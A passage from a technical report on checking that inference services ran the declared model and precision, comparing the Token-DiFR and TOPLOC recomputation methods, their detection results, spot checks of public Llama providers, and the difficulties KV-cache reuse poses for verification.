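Services usually pick tokens partly at random. The model gives every possible token a score, the software adds random noise to each, and the token with the highest total wins. The noise comes from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can add the same noise. The method that Karvonen and colleagues call Token-DiFR then calculates

gap = total of the verifier's best token − total of the operator's token

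The gap is zero when the original run and the recomputation choose the same token, which happened for more than 98 percent of tokens. A small gap suggests rounding differences, while a large one suggests that the original run was a different computation from the one claimed. The verifier caps extreme values and averages the gaps over many tokens.

The tests covered 2,000 prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The reference was an H200 running vLLM. Honest variations used an A100, four GPUs instead of one, or Hugging Face's serving software instead of vLLM. Incorrect settings included storing the weights at 4 bits per value, storing the KV cache at 8 bits per value, and raising the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is.

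For the two 8-billion-parameter models, the differences between machines hardly mattered, and a few thousand tokens were enough to detect all these incorrect settings. Detection was harder for the 30-billion-parameter model. The table gives detection scores when both A100s and H200s count as honest. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and the scores cover only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1 percent of honest batches.

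| Tokens per decision | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With the same GPU type, layout and software on both sides, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change.

These results exclude the Hugging Face software, which differed too much from vLLM on this model. For 99 percent of tokens, the gap stayed below 2.26 with the honest Hugging Face run, compared with 1.35 for 4-bit weights and 0.52 for the 8-bit cache. Changing the serving software alone therefore produced larger gaps than a serious reduction in precision. Karvonen and colleagues decided not to count such a large difference as harmless noise. This is reasonable for a customer who wants a particular model, but a verifier following the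 same rule would reject an operator that had honestly declared its model and precision.

Another approach compares numbers from inside the model. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the operator saves the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, compressed to 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes the values and mainly counts how many differ in their exponent, the part of a number that gives its rough size. A record fails if more than 38 of the 128 differ.

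| Comparison | Values that differ, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Honest, A100 and RTX 4090 in any combination | at most 20 |
| Honest, three different attention kernels | at most 28 |
| Hidden instructions added to the prompt | at least 67 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no misses, but they chose the threshold after analyzing the same error statistics. Their hardware comparisons used at most two GPUs, and their models had 8 to 70 billion parameters. The method distinguished a different model by a wide margin, which is more reassuring than the perfect score because it leaves room for more noise in production. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference was small, and Ong and colleagues doubt that the method can separate the two reliably unless the hardware and the attention kernel match.

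Karvonen and colleagues measured how much more data this kind of method needs when the two sides use different GPUs. When both sides used H200s, their own version needed 0.28 bytes per token to detect an 8-bit KV cache almost perfectly in the 30-billion-parameter model. When the operator used an A100 instead, their version needed 7.25 bytes, about 26 times as much. TOPLOC's requirement rose from 0.56 to 32 bytes.

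A verifier who only wants to know whether the chips served users could ignore small differences in precision. These differences matter more for compute accounting, because a service that runs at lower precision than declared probably needs less chip time than the verifier assumes.

Both methods have also been used outside the testbed. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a reasoning model trained on scattered machines, describes using TOPLOC to check inference from untrusted contributors. It says that checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating. This figure compares waiting times, which are long for long answers because tokens are generated one after another, so the saving in GPU-hours may be closer to the factor of three to five.

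Karvonen and colleagues also checked five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results fell between the researchers' own 16-bit run and their run with an 8-bit KV cache, consistent with its advertised precision, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit model it advertised. The other three differed more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, put an older set of standard instructions in front of the prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. The test can't provide error rates because no one outside the companies knew exactly what was running, but it does show that leaving a detail out of the declaration can make the results look like they came from a different model.

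Neither method has a published test on a model served from dozens of GPUs. Production services often use speculative decoding, in which a smaller model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them. Karvonen and colleagues sketch how to verify one version of this, if the server records how it chose each token, but didn't test it. Both studies cover only inference, so checking a declared training run would need a separate method, such as rerunning a few steps from a saved checkpoint.

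### When the answer depends on an earlier request

Reusing the KV cache from an earlier request wouldn't change the answer in exact arithmetic. But that cache was computed in another batch, perhaps on another machine or before a software update, so the rounding can differ.

A bit-for-bit rerun would therefore have to reconstruct the earlier batch too. If the request in that batch had also reused a cache, the verifier would have to reconstruct the batch that produced it. Storing the cache would avoid this, but for Llama 2 70B it would take 328 kilobytes per token, about 1,600 times the 200 bytes that Cankaya and colleagues allow for each token of the answer.

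An approximate check can recompute the whole prompt from its text and treat any difference from the original computation as noise. If users' software resends the full conversation with every message, the recorded request contains all the text. If the service stores the conversation instead, the verifier also needs the earlier records, which the operator has to keep for as long as later answers can depend on them.

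Recomputing everything also loses the computation saved by reuse. DeepSeek's prefill nodes each computed about 32,200 new tokens per second. At that speed, rerunning a full day of the service's work without reuse would take about 280 nodes, more than the 227 that ran it. Rerunning a 1 percent sample would take about three.

Published tests answer only part of the question about caches. Ong and colleagues generated every answer with a KV cache and checked it without one. Errors grew as the answer went on, but only moderately over about 2,000 tokens. Requests to Kimi average more than four times that length in input alone. Neither Ong and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues list caches from earlier requests among the conditions in their main experiments, so their error rates may not hold for a service that reuses more than half of its input.

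Ong and colleagues say they ran no tests on compressed caches. Karvonen and colleagues tested an 8-bit cache, but as an error to detect. LMSYS uses one byte per value in its DeepSeek deployment, so a verifier may well find 8-bit caches declared and permitted, and should then use the same precision in the rerun. Karvonen and colleagues always compared the 8-bit cache with a 16-bit reference, so their experiments don't show how closely two 8-bit runs on different machines would agree. They also suggest setting the tolerance by the difference an 8-bit cache causes, which would reduce false alarms but let through any error that causes a smaller difference.

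Sending KV caches between data centers would also require far more storage than planned. In the case study from *Prefill-as-a-Service*, 96 GPUs exchange 13 gigabits of KV cache per second between data centers. At the same rate per GPU, 100,000 GPUs would send about 1.7 terabytes per second, roughly 40 times the traffic that Cankaya and colleagues planned for. Storing a year of this traffic would take more than 50,000 petabytes. The operator would have to regenerate the caches on demand instead, and they would have to be bit-for-bit identical to the originals to match their hashes.

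### The methods compared

| Method | What must stay the same between testbed and data center | Largest setting tested |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnect limit | how much data serving sends across the boundary, and how often training synchronizes across it | two servers with four GPUs in total |
| Chip telemetry | the kinds of workload, the serving software and the interval between readings | up to eight GPUs in one server, nine GPU types |
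| Classifier for supply current | the kinds of workload, and training steps short enough for the recording | one GPU |
| Facility power meter | synchronized training steps, unsmoothed power, and serving without a regular cycle | a simulated facility |
| Reference recording on the operator's machine | the declared workloads, software and sensor since the recording | one GPU, 23.4 hours |
| Recomputation | the rounding behavior of hardware and kernels, the precision, and the handling of the KV cache | controlled tests on up to four GPUs; spot checks of five public services; inference checks during one decentralized training run |
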